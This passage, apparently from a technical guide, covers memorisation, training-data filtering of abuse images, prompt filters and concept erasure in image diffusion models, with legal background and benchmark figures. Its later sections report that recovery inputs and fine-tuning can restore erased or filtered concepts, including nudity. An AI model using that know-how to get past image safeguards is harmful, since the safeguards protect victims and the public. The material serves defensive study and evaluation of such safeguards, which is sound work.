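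Casey Meehan and colleagues (2020) proposed an older test that compares how far generated and held-out pictures are from the training set. With its standard reference distribution, it flagged 10 of the same 24 generators. Majhi and Bagchi show why with a simple model that never sees the training set and draws points from a bell curve slightly narrower than the real data's. The model's points lie near the centre, so they are closer than usual to every real point, and the older test reports copying with near certainty. The relabelling test gives the same model a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying.

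### Testing single pictures

To find out which pictures a model copies, Majhi and Bagchi used MemBench, a collection of prompts known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could still obtain 61 of the original pictures. For each one, they generated pictures from its trigger prompts and took the median SSCD score against the original. They did the same for 300 control captions whose pictures the model had not memorised, comparing each control with its own original. The p-value of a picture is

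p = (1 + number of controls with an equal or higher score) / 301

With 61 tests, a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about three false results even if the model had copied nothing. The researchers instead sorted the p-values from smallest to largest, found the last position k where the p-value was at most 0.05 × k/61, and accepted every picture up to that position. On average, at most 5% of the accepted pictures should be false results.

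Majhi and Bagchi accepted 36 of the 61. At k = 36 the limit is 0.0295, so a picture could be accepted even if seven controls scored higher. The usual rule, which flags a picture if any generated version scores above 0.5, flagged 39, including 30 of those 36. A single close match is enough to trigger that rule, whereas their test used the median score, which reflects what a prompt typically produces. When they applied the test to the highest score instead, using 12 generated pictures for every original and control, they accepted about 46. A builder who wants to catch occasional copies should therefore use the highest score for both originals and controls.

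A more obvious test wrongly identifies many pictures as copies. It generates a picture from the caption of a training picture, such as "lighthouse at sunset", and checks whether the result resembles the original more than it resembles random training pictures. It usually will, even without memorisation, because the caption describes the original. When Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 2,365 control pictures that the model had not memorised, the test classified 596 as copies.

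The controls must also keep each caption's pictures together. Mixing pictures from many captions hides the differences between captions. Doing so made the null distribution three times too narrow, which raised the number of accepted pictures from 36 to 47. Using more control captions helps, but generating more pictures per caption makes little difference. Two generated pictures for each original gave about the same result as twelve.

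Stable Diffusion 2 can copy a template shared by many pictures, so its output needs to be compared with all of them. Majhi and Bagchi tested 197 prompts, mostly from a flooring company's product pages, and first compared each prompt's results only with the picture that belonged to that caption. None of the 164 pictures passed the test. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures had an SSCD score above 0.5 with some picture in the set, because the model reproduced the room but not the particular floor. When they compared each prompt's results with all the candidate pictures, 189 of the 197 prompts stood out. The control captions were not about flooring, so the 5% guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but the typical score was 0.72, and no control scored above 0.16.

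### Warning signals during sampling

A service can also look for signs of copying while it generates a picture. In 2024 Yuxin Wen and colleagues showed that prompts which trigger copies have an unusually strong effect on the noise estimate. The signal is the length of the difference that guidance amplifies:

| epsilon_θ(x_t, t, c) − epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) |

A guided sampler already computes the estimates with and without the prompt, so the check adds almost no computation. At the first step, Majhi and Bagchi measured a median of 2.5 for MemBench's trigger prompts and 0.9 for control captions.

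Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, explain why this signal works best under heavy noise. Under heavy noise, the log-density curves about equally in every direction, so the length of the score reflects how sharp a peak is. Under light noise, some directions are much steeper than others. For a bell curve with variance 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 0.1 from the centre gives a score of length 10 in the narrow direction but only 0.1 in the wide one. They therefore add a second measurement at a low-noise setting, the angle between the unconditional score and the change the prompt makes to it. For memorised pictures, the two tend to point the same way. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, the combined signal separated prompts that produce memorised pictures from other prompts better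 than earlier methods that also avoid full sampling, and it was about five times faster than the best of them.

Attention is another signal of copying, but its pattern depends on the kind of copy. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found that the end-of-text marker receives unusually high attention when Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes an exact copy. When version 2.0 makes a template copy, other tokens stand out, and the marker receives less attention than usual in the early steps. A detector that checks only for high attention on this marker would therefore miss template copies.

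Models without prompts need signals from inside the denoiser. Checking such a signal at every step makes false alarms more likely. With 18 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 60% of harmless pictures would trigger at least one. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They record the highest warning score over the whole sampling path for each picture in a harmless set, then set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of new harmless pictures should exceed it at any step. On CIFAR-10 the method caught more than 99% of copies, often well before sampling finished. The test was easier than real use, though, because it left out every picture with an SSCD score between 0.5 and 0.9.

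### Fixes applied while sampling

Several methods reduce copying without retraining the model. Some insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Wen and colleagues adjust the prompt's vectors before sampling until the warning signal falls below a target. Jie Ren and colleagues shift attention towards the start-of-text marker and away from the tokens that trigger copying. Kim and No, who traced much of Stable Diffusion 1.4's copying to its padding, replace the padding with exclamation marks and blank out the end marker. Their method can run on every prompt, so it doesn't need a detector.

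Zhao and colleagues instead change the guidance formula. Their method, GUARD, makes a second estimate, epsilon₊, with less attention on the suspicious tokens. It then steers towards that estimate and away from the ordinary one:

epsilon = epsilon(∅) + w · [ epsilon₊(c) − epsilon(∅) ] − r · [ epsilon(c) − epsilon(∅) ]

Here w sets the strength of the pull towards the altered estimate, and r sets the strength of the push away from the original. A strong push without the pull can ruin the picture.

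Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, target an even smaller part of the network. An attention layer contains several heads, which calculate attention separately. In each of the first four cross-attention layers, they ranked the heads by how much their attention changed between the real prompt and an empty one. Weakening the top three heads in a layer sharply reduced copying, while weakening the bottom three made almost no difference. Their fix reduces only the part of a head's output that lies along the change caused by the prompt. If the output is (3, 4) with the prompt and (0, 4) without it, the change is (3, 0), and removing half of that part leaves (1.5, 4).

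Majhi and Bagchi reran their test on the 61 MemBench pictures with the older fixes, generating new controls for each:

| Fix | Pictures accepted as copied | Pictures with any score above 0.5 | Share of generated pictures above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 24.7% |
| Four random tokens in the prompt | 11 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Four random numbers in the prompt | 10 | 22 | 10.0% |
| Ren and colleagues' attention change | 6 | 17 | 6.3% |
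| Wen and colleagues' adjusted prompt | 0 | 21 | 4.0% |
| The same, with a stricter target | 0 | 9 | 1.2% |

Most of these fixes appear to roughly halve copying under the usual 0.5 rule, but their effect on the median scores is larger. Across the 61 pictures, the median SSCD score fell from 0.33 to 0.07 or less under every fix, about the same as for the controls. However, a zero in the first column of results doesn't mean that copying has stopped. If a trigger prompt produced a close match 4% of the time, someone who tried it 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one.

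Majhi and Bagchi did not test Kim and No's padding change, GUARD or Lian and colleagues' method, so we can't compare these newer fixes on the same terms. All the fixes leave the memorised pictures in the weights. They can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the fixes.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from old versions of Stable Diffusion. Kim and No noted in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. A November 2026 paper by Lian and colleagues still used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Those versions have known trigger prompts, which makes methods easy to compare.

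Related models can copy the same training pictures. Majhi and Bagchi accepted 35 of the 61 MemBench pictures as copies for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which continued version 1.4's training, and 32 of these were among the 36 they accepted for version 1.4. For a later version of RealisticVision, they accepted 30, including 29 of those 36. A builder who starts from someone else's model should therefore first run the prompts known to trigger copies in the original.

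Aimon Rahman and colleagues reported in 2024 that research video models could reproduce training clips. Tests of video have to compare movement as well as individual frames, since a new-looking scene can still repeat a training clip's motion. The developers of the leading commercial image and video generators keep their training data private, so only they can run the full tests. Outsiders can still look for suspicious repetition or for matches on the web.

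### What a copy means in law

None of these thresholds is a legal standard. English copyright law, for example, covers copying a substantial part of a work, so a partial or template copy may matter even if most of its pixels differ from the original. Courts also have to decide separately whether a generated picture infringes copyright and whether the model itself does.

The main English ruling so far is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, given by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith in the High Court on 4 November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the examples in evidence. The court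 therefore did not decide whether the generated pictures infringed copyright.

Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Under the statute, an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a set of model weights. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy, or have once contained one, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won a limited part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model had generated pictures with its watermarks.

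The reasoning depends on how the parties argued the case. Getty did not claim that the model stored copies of its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide what extraction experiments prove. Nasr and colleagues' results make that question harder, because Stable Diffusion's weights contain no picture files but can produce a close match to a particular photograph when given the right caption.

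A week later, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case over song lyrics brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. It held that a language model's weights contain a copy of memorised lyrics if simple prompts can reproduce them. On that reasoning, a successful extraction test could be direct evidence that the model itself contains a copy. In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed artists to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work, but decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

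The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026, so English law on this point may still change. Until the law is settled, a builder who finds a copy has good reason to keep a record of the prompt, the settings and the matching picture, and to fix the problem before release, while retraining is still an option.

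## Filtering harmful material out of the training data

Removing harmful pictures before training stops a model from copying them, but the model may still generate similar pictures by combining what it learned from harmless ones.

### Models combine what they learn separately

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested this with drawings that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained a diffusion model on some of the eight combinations and had it generate the others. The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from them in one property, and finally those that differed in two.

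This ability can appear suddenly because errors in separate properties add up, as they do with long prompts. If the errors are independent and accuracy on each of three properties rises from 50% to 90%, the share of entirely correct pictures rises from 12.5% to 73%. A test halfway through training can therefore miss an ability that the finished model will have.

The same happens with photographs. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained models on faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. The training data included unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men, and a diffusion transformer generated a convincing unsmiling blond man. A model that predicted tokens from a fixed vocabulary produced a badly distorted face. The diffusion model combined properties less reliably when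 labels were vague or incomplete, as is common on the web.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) offers a possible mechanism, extending the idea that networks work on patches. If each part of a picture depends on only a few pixels and a few of the requested properties, the model can put familiar parts together in new ways. Bradley studied models that had to draw more objects than any training picture contained. Only the successful ones had this structure, and imposing it on a failing model made it succeed.

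Models are limited in how far they can combine and extend what they have learned. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 pixels and above. When a model had to combine properties, the number of different combinations in its training data mattered more than the number of pictures. So the variety that makes a model useful probably also makes it better at producing unwanted combinations.

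To prevent a model from generating pictures that combine two things, its builder has to remove every picture of at least one of them from the training data. For child sexual abuse images, this means removing either all sexual content or all pictures of children.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The abuse images themselves have to go in any case. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B, the list of web images behind Stable Diffusion, included many hundreds of known abuse images. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

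Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly used hashes, short fingerprints computed from a picture. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a computer can find matches without anyone viewing the images. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find other possible abuse images, which outside organisations then checked. The news site 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of them externally validated. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, some of the images came from mainstream social media sites.

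LAION withdrew the list, then published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes checking the old list against 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and against hashes from Thiel. The three sources produced 18, 1,129 and 1,714 matches respectively, a total of 2,861. LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one source. The 2,236 include Thiel's 1,008, and many of the others probably no longer worked.

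LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only images that the organisations already knew about, because hashes cannot find abuse images that nobody has reported. The cleaned list still has 5.5 billion entries, and a stricter version also leaves out most sexual content. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and advised anyone collecting web pictures to use hash lists as well.

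About one link in 2.6 million was removed. According to the Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, so few images did not necessarily change the model's output drastically, since it could already combine sexual content with children. But the report said the images probably had some influence, and warned that repeated copies of an image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Cleaning the list does not change models already trained on it.

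### The nudity filter in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI removed sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornography, according to Fortune (2022).

The filter used a LAION classifier that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1, so the filter removed even some pictures that scored as probably harmless. This cut the number of people in the training data so sharply that users had trouble generating them, as the company acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). For version 2.1, Stability AI raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further. Most of the abuse images that LAION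 later matched scored above 0.99, so even the looser filter would have caught them.

Three papers compared the filtered models with earlier versions. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) used 4,703 prompts from a collection designed to provoke inappropriate pictures. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) used prompts from the same collection. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) generated ten pictures for each of 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual.

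| Comparison | Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, versions 1.4 and 2.0 | Pictures with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 | 48% |
| *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, versions 1.4 and 2.1 | Detections of explicit content | 376 | 197 | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues, versions 1.5 and 2.1 | Share of pictures classified as unsafe | 20.9% | 14.4% | 31% |

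The filter may not have caused the whole reduction, because version 2 also had a new text encoder. Wu and colleagues found that version 2.1 responded less to explicit sexual words but still produced nude figures for some prompts about art.

Correcting a filter after training also takes a lot of computation. Gandikota and colleagues estimate that retraining on the filtered data takes 150,000 GPU-hours, which is one reason researchers try to erase concepts from finished models instead. The Decoder reported that Mostaque pointed out to critics of the filter that they could fine-tune the open weights on sexual content.

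### Removing children instead

The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Because generating abuse images is illegal, they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They filtered children out of the training data and tested whether the model could still combine "child" with "glasses".

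The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. On about 10,000 captioned web pictures of people, the best results for each kind of input were:

| Input | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

A detector that finds 94% of the pictures of children in a dataset with 100 million of them misses 6 million. To miss fewer than 1,000, it would have to find more than 99.999%. The most accurate method was also too slow for a second dataset, of 34 million pictures with faces, where it would have needed an estimated 11,920 days of processing. Creţu and colleagues instead used a faster method, which found 87.3% of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of them in the dataset.

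They then trained models with Stable Diffusion 1's design on each dataset, with and without filtering, and kept everything else as similar as possible. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

To measure difficulty, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the difficulty is the smallest n for which

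1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ target probability

With r = 0.2 and a target of 95%, 13 attempts give a 94.5% chance of at least one success and 14 give 95.6%, so n = 14.

Creţu and colleagues found that the filtered models needed at most 12 prompts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, which means each attempt succeeded at least 22% of the time. To raise the number of prompts needed to 10,000, a filter would have to lower that rate to about 0.03%. The filter did have some effect, since the raters thought the children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older.

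Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After training on 1,000 pictures of children, one filtered model needed only one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra prompts.

Even a perfect filter would not stop someone from teaching a model the excluded material later through fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues imitated such a filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. They could not get the model to draw the character from prompts alone. After they fine-tuned it on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

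The filter also affected harmless prompts. On the dataset of faces, the filtered model did worse on the prompt "playground", probably because most playground pictures with faces show children. "Mother" produced older women, and both "mother" and "woman" produced more paintings and other stylised pictures. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others on the web dataset, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. A standard measure of overall picture quality hardly changed in most tests, so a builder has to check related prompts individually.

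The stand-in limits what we can conclude from these results about real abuse images, which are more complex than pictures of a child wearing glasses. The training sets were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because more pictures of children would get through and the models would combine concepts better. But larger datasets should also reduce the difficulty with prompts such as "playground".

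### What filtering still achieves

Filtering stops prompts from producing a broad concept when it removes almost all examples of that concept from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite an OpenAI model trained on data without people. Its developers could not get it to draw a person, but few customers would want an image generator with that limit.

A partial filter can still help if the weights are closed, because it makes each attempt less likely to succeed and other safeguards can lower the success rate further. Suppose r is 0.2 after filtering, and the company's output check independently blocks 95% of the harmful pictures. The success rate falls to 0.01 and n rises from 14 to 299, which gives the company many more chances to notice the attempts and close the account. But the two safeguards may fail on the same pictures, and a determined person can use several accounts. Creţu and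 colleagues tested filtering only by itself, so we don't yet know how much it adds to other safeguards.

In their experiments, filtering gave open-weight models no lasting protection against someone willing to fine-tune them. Developers of these models still need to remove known abuse images from the training data, because possessing the images is illegal and a model could reproduce a real victim's picture.

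### Generated images in the training data

The data pipeline also has to handle pictures made by other models. LAION-5B should contain few of them, because its web data dates from September 2022 or earlier, but newer collections can contain many.

Repeated training on generated data reduces variety. Suppose each model outputs −1 and +1 in the same proportions as its training set, which consists of 100 numbers drawn from the previous model. Chance makes one value slightly more common, and nothing restores the balance. On average, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations, and eventually one value disappears. Guidance can speed this up because it also reduces the variance, as in the earlier example with bell curves.

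Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that image generators trained repeatedly on generated pictures lost quality or variety unless each round of training included enough new real pictures. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that models avoided this decline when generated data were added to the original real data instead of replacing them. Builders should therefore keep the real pictures and limit the share of generated ones. Generated pictures also need the same checks for duplicates and abuse as real ones, because they can reproduce another model's training data.

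Generated pictures are hard to detect because detectors go out of date. Wu and colleagues tested one that recognised 98.4% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures but only 36.7% of SDXL's. For a second detector, which also used the prompt, the figure fell from 96.0% to 81.7%. Further training on newer pictures raised the second detector's accuracy to at least 96.6% on every version tested. A builder who relies on such a detector has to retrain it as new generators appear.

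## Blocking harmful images from a trained model

A model trained on filtered data can still produce many kinds of harmful picture, so builders add safeguards after training. A service can refuse the prompt, steer the sampler away from unsafe content, change the model's weights, or check the finished picture before showing it.

### Screening the prompt

A prompt filter is a classifier that scores a request before the image model runs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free one that accepts both text and images. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. A service that uses the scores can set its own threshold for refusing requests. A lower threshold blocks more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

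Harmful requests are usually a small minority, so even a low false-refusal rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 96% of the harmful requests misses 400 a day. If it also refuses 0.4% of the harmless ones, it wrongly blocks about 400,000, and only 2.3% of its refusals are correct.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is unusual in reporting both kinds of error. The GPT-4o image generator is autoregressive, but its filters would work the same way around a diffusion model. OpenAI first tested the system with only its prompt and output filters, then let the chat model refuse requests as well:

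| Test prompts | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | False refusals, filters only | False refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by a program for the same purpose | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and raised false refusals by 8.5 points. The false-refusal rate was far lower on the real-world prompts, probably because fewer of them were borderline.

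Developers make a policy choice about what to refuse. In the same release, OpenAI refused requests for images in the style of a living artist but allowed images of adult public figures, who could opt out. Its earlier DALL-E models had tried to block images of all public figures.

A prompt filter can miss prompts that produce harmful images without using harmful words, such as the art prompts that led Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw nude figures. When a user edits an uploaded picture, the prompt "change the clothes" may be harmless if the picture shows a shop mannequin but harmful if it shows a real person. OpenAI says that Images 2.5, released in September 2026, therefore analyses the prompt and any uploaded picture together.

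### Steering the sampler away from unsafe content

If a prompt passes the filter, the sampler can still avoid unsafe content. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced safe latent diffusion in 2022. It adds a correction to the usual guided noise estimate, epsilon_w. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the formula as

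epsilon_safe = epsilon_w − gamma ⊙ [ epsilon_θ(x_t, t, h) − epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) ]

Here h is a written description of unsafe content and ∅ is the empty prompt. The bracket is the direction in which the unsafe description would push the picture. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the picture has its own multiplier, gamma. Gamma is above zero only where the user's prompt pushes the picture towards the unsafe description.

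Suppose the guided estimate at one position is 0.9, the estimate for the unsafe description is 0.5 and the estimate for the empty prompt is 0.1. With gamma at 1.5, the corrected estimate is 0.9 − 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.3. Where gamma is zero, the estimate stays at 0.9. An ordinary negative prompt can't be turned off at individual positions, so it acts on the whole picture. The correction needs a third network evaluation at each step, so sampling takes about 50% more computation.

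Kil and colleagues argue that one description is too blunt for a broad category such as sexual content. A weak correction leaves the content in place, and a strong one distorts harmless parts of the picture. Their own method divides the category into narrower groups and pairs each with a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". It works in three stages:

1. At each step, measure the angle between the push from the user's prompt and the push from the unsafe category. Start correcting once the two point in nearly the same direction.
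2. Use the attention layers to find which parts of the picture match each group. This produces a mask M, with values near 1 in those parts and near 0 elsewhere.
3. Inside the mask, add s · M ⊙ [ epsilon(safe alternative) − epsilon(unsafe group) ] to the noise estimate, where s sets the strength.

The second stage also compares the picture with example images, so it can catch a prompt that suggests a drug deal without naming one. In the paper's tests, the method beat other methods that leave the weights unchanged and matched those that retrain the model.

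### Erased stable diffusion

Safety guidance is part of the sampling program, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Concept erasure changes the weights instead. In erased stable diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model learns to steer away from a concept whenever a prompt names it. Training needs the concept's name, c, but no pictures:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and edit the other.
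2. Give the edited copy the name c and run its sampler from pure noise down to a randomly chosen noise level t. The result is a noised sample x_t.
3. Run the frozen copy on x_t twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
4. Combine its two noise estimates into a target:

   target = epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) − eta · [ epsilon_θ(x_t, t, c) − epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) ]

5. Adjust the edited copy so that its estimate for c moves closer to the target, then repeat from step 2.

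The target is the usual guidance formula with a negative guidance scale, w = −eta. After training, the edited model's output already includes this correction, so sampling needs no extra evaluations.

Suppose the builder wants to erase +1 from the model trained on the two-number dataset. Under very heavy noise, the clean estimate is about 0 with no label and +1 with the label "+1". With eta = 1, the target is 0 − (1 − 0) = −1, so a request for +1 now leads towards −1. But the training loss doesn't correct the estimate with no label. If that estimate stays the same, the model still returns +1 half the time when it has no label.

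The builder also chooses which weights to train. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and suits concepts tied to a name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes other layers of the U-Net and suits content, such as nudity, that can appear without being named in the prompt.

A model trained to block a concept under one name may still produce it from other descriptions. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of the same form but trains on random blends of many descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". It also trains on reference pictures to help the model tell the concept apart from things that look similar.

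### Unified concept editing

Unified concept editing (UCE), published by Gandikota and colleagues in 2024, calculates the new weights directly, without training. A cross-attention layer multiplies each word's vector c by a matrix W to get the word's key, and by another matrix to get its value. UCE changes both matrices so that the erased word gets nearly the same key and value as a harmless replacement.

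Let c_i be a word to erase, r_i its replacement and c_j a word to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

Σ_i |W c_i − W_old r_i|² + Σ_j |W c_j − W_old c_j|²

The first sum is the error in redirecting the erased words, and the second is the change to the preserved ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = ( Σ_i W_old r_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) · ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ )^(−1)

The last factor is a matrix inverse, which exists if the listed words cover every direction in the vector space. Otherwise, the builder adds a small term that keeps W close to W_old.

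Suppose word vectors have two numbers and W_old is the single row (5, 1). The erased word is (1, 0), with an output of 5, and its replacement is (0, 1), with an output of 1. If the builder preserves only the replacement's output, the new W is (1, 1) and both words give 1. But the output for a related word at (0.6, 0.8) also falls, from 3.8 to 1.4, which the builder did not intend.

Adding the related word to the preserved list gives W = (1.72, 1.96). The related word's output recovers to 2.6, but the erased word's output rises to 1.72 and the replacement's to 1.96. The result is a compromise because W has only two numbers and can't meet all three requirements exactly. Real word vectors are much longer, with 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so UCE can handle many words before their requirements conflict.

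*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) used 25 kinds of object to study how erasing one concept affects related ones. Erasing "English springer", a dog breed, badly damaged the model's pictures of other breeds but left most vehicles and buildings unaffected. It also affected bell cotes (small bell towers) and oboes, which the model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time before the erasure. Redirecting a concept to a synonym preserved other concepts but failed to erase the original. Redirecting it to a close relative, such as another spaniel, worked best and did less damage than redirecting it to the empty prompt.

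### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Both ESD and UCE can stop a concept's name from producing a picture of it without removing the model's ability to generate the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls this avoidance. It differs from removal, which makes the concept unlikely to appear whatever the input.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten kinds of object and three art styles. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to denoise pictures of the concept badly. The task-vector method first trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. RECE repeats a closed-form edit similar to UCE's.

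The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested concept. The recovery test searched for inputs that would bring the concept back.

| Method | Erased concept, direct prompts | Erased concept, recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
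| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE and STEREO scored similarly on direct prompts, at 4.4% and 0.0%, but UCE scored 71.2% on the recovery test. That is close to the 78% that the unedited model scored in a related test, so the model had kept most of the ability UCE was meant to remove. STEREO scored only 6.3% on the recovery test, but it was 22 percentage points worse than UCE on unrelated concepts.

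This trade-off arises because concepts share weights. UCE redirects a few words but doesn't change the layers that draw shapes and textures, so the model keeps both its ability to draw other pictures and the erased concept. Removing the concept requires weakening those layers, which also draw everything else. The size of the trade-off depends on the method. In this test, the task-vector method resisted recovery as well as STEREO did and kept 60.4% accuracy on unrelated concepts.

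The ranking also depends on the recovery test. RECE's figure was 58.2% in the first test but only 7.2% in a second. When Lu and colleagues supplied partly finished pictures instead of prompts, STEREO's figure rose to as much as 21.2%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 3.2% or below.

### Benchmarks and audits since late 2025

Later work has found the same gap between direct prompts and other inputs. For *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased the ten CIFAR-10 categories, such as aeroplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Direct prompts produced the concept 96.1% of the time before erasure, and still did so 26.5% of the time with ESD and 18.5% with UCE. These rates after erasure are much higher than Lu and colleagues', but the two studies used different concepts and different programs to recognise them.

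With prompts chosen to defeat the erasure, the rates rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE. A third method, Receler, which trains against such prompts, stayed at about 15%. In the hardest tests, which used inputs other than ordinary text, models erased without such training produced the concept more than 90% of the time. Weng and colleagues reduced recovery of the erased concept by up to 40% by replacing suspicious parts of the picture with fresh noise during sampling.

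Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts, with access to the internals of both the original and the edited model. Adjusting the edited model's internal activations often restored objects and nudity. Bicycles reappeared in at least 81% of test pictures for every method. Monet's style never reappeared, and recovery was limited for most other styles and copyrighted characters.

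Their result is weaker evidence of hidden information in the edited model than it may seem, because the adjustments came from the original model and carried information about the concept. Some restored pictures also contained only textures or parts typical of the concept. The audit does show that the edited model can still use such information when it is supplied, which matters most if an outsider also has the original weights.

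Nearly all of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE relies on each word having a fixed vector that enters every cross-attention layer. In Stable Diffusion 3 and similar transformers, text and image tokens influence one another, so the word vectors change from layer to layer and UCE's formula doesn't apply directly. Daiheng Gao and colleagues' EraseAnything (2024) adapted erasure to FLUX.1 by training a LoRA adapter. Kil and colleagues' guidance method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 without changes to the algorithm. We don't yet know whether erased concepts are harder to recover in the newer models.

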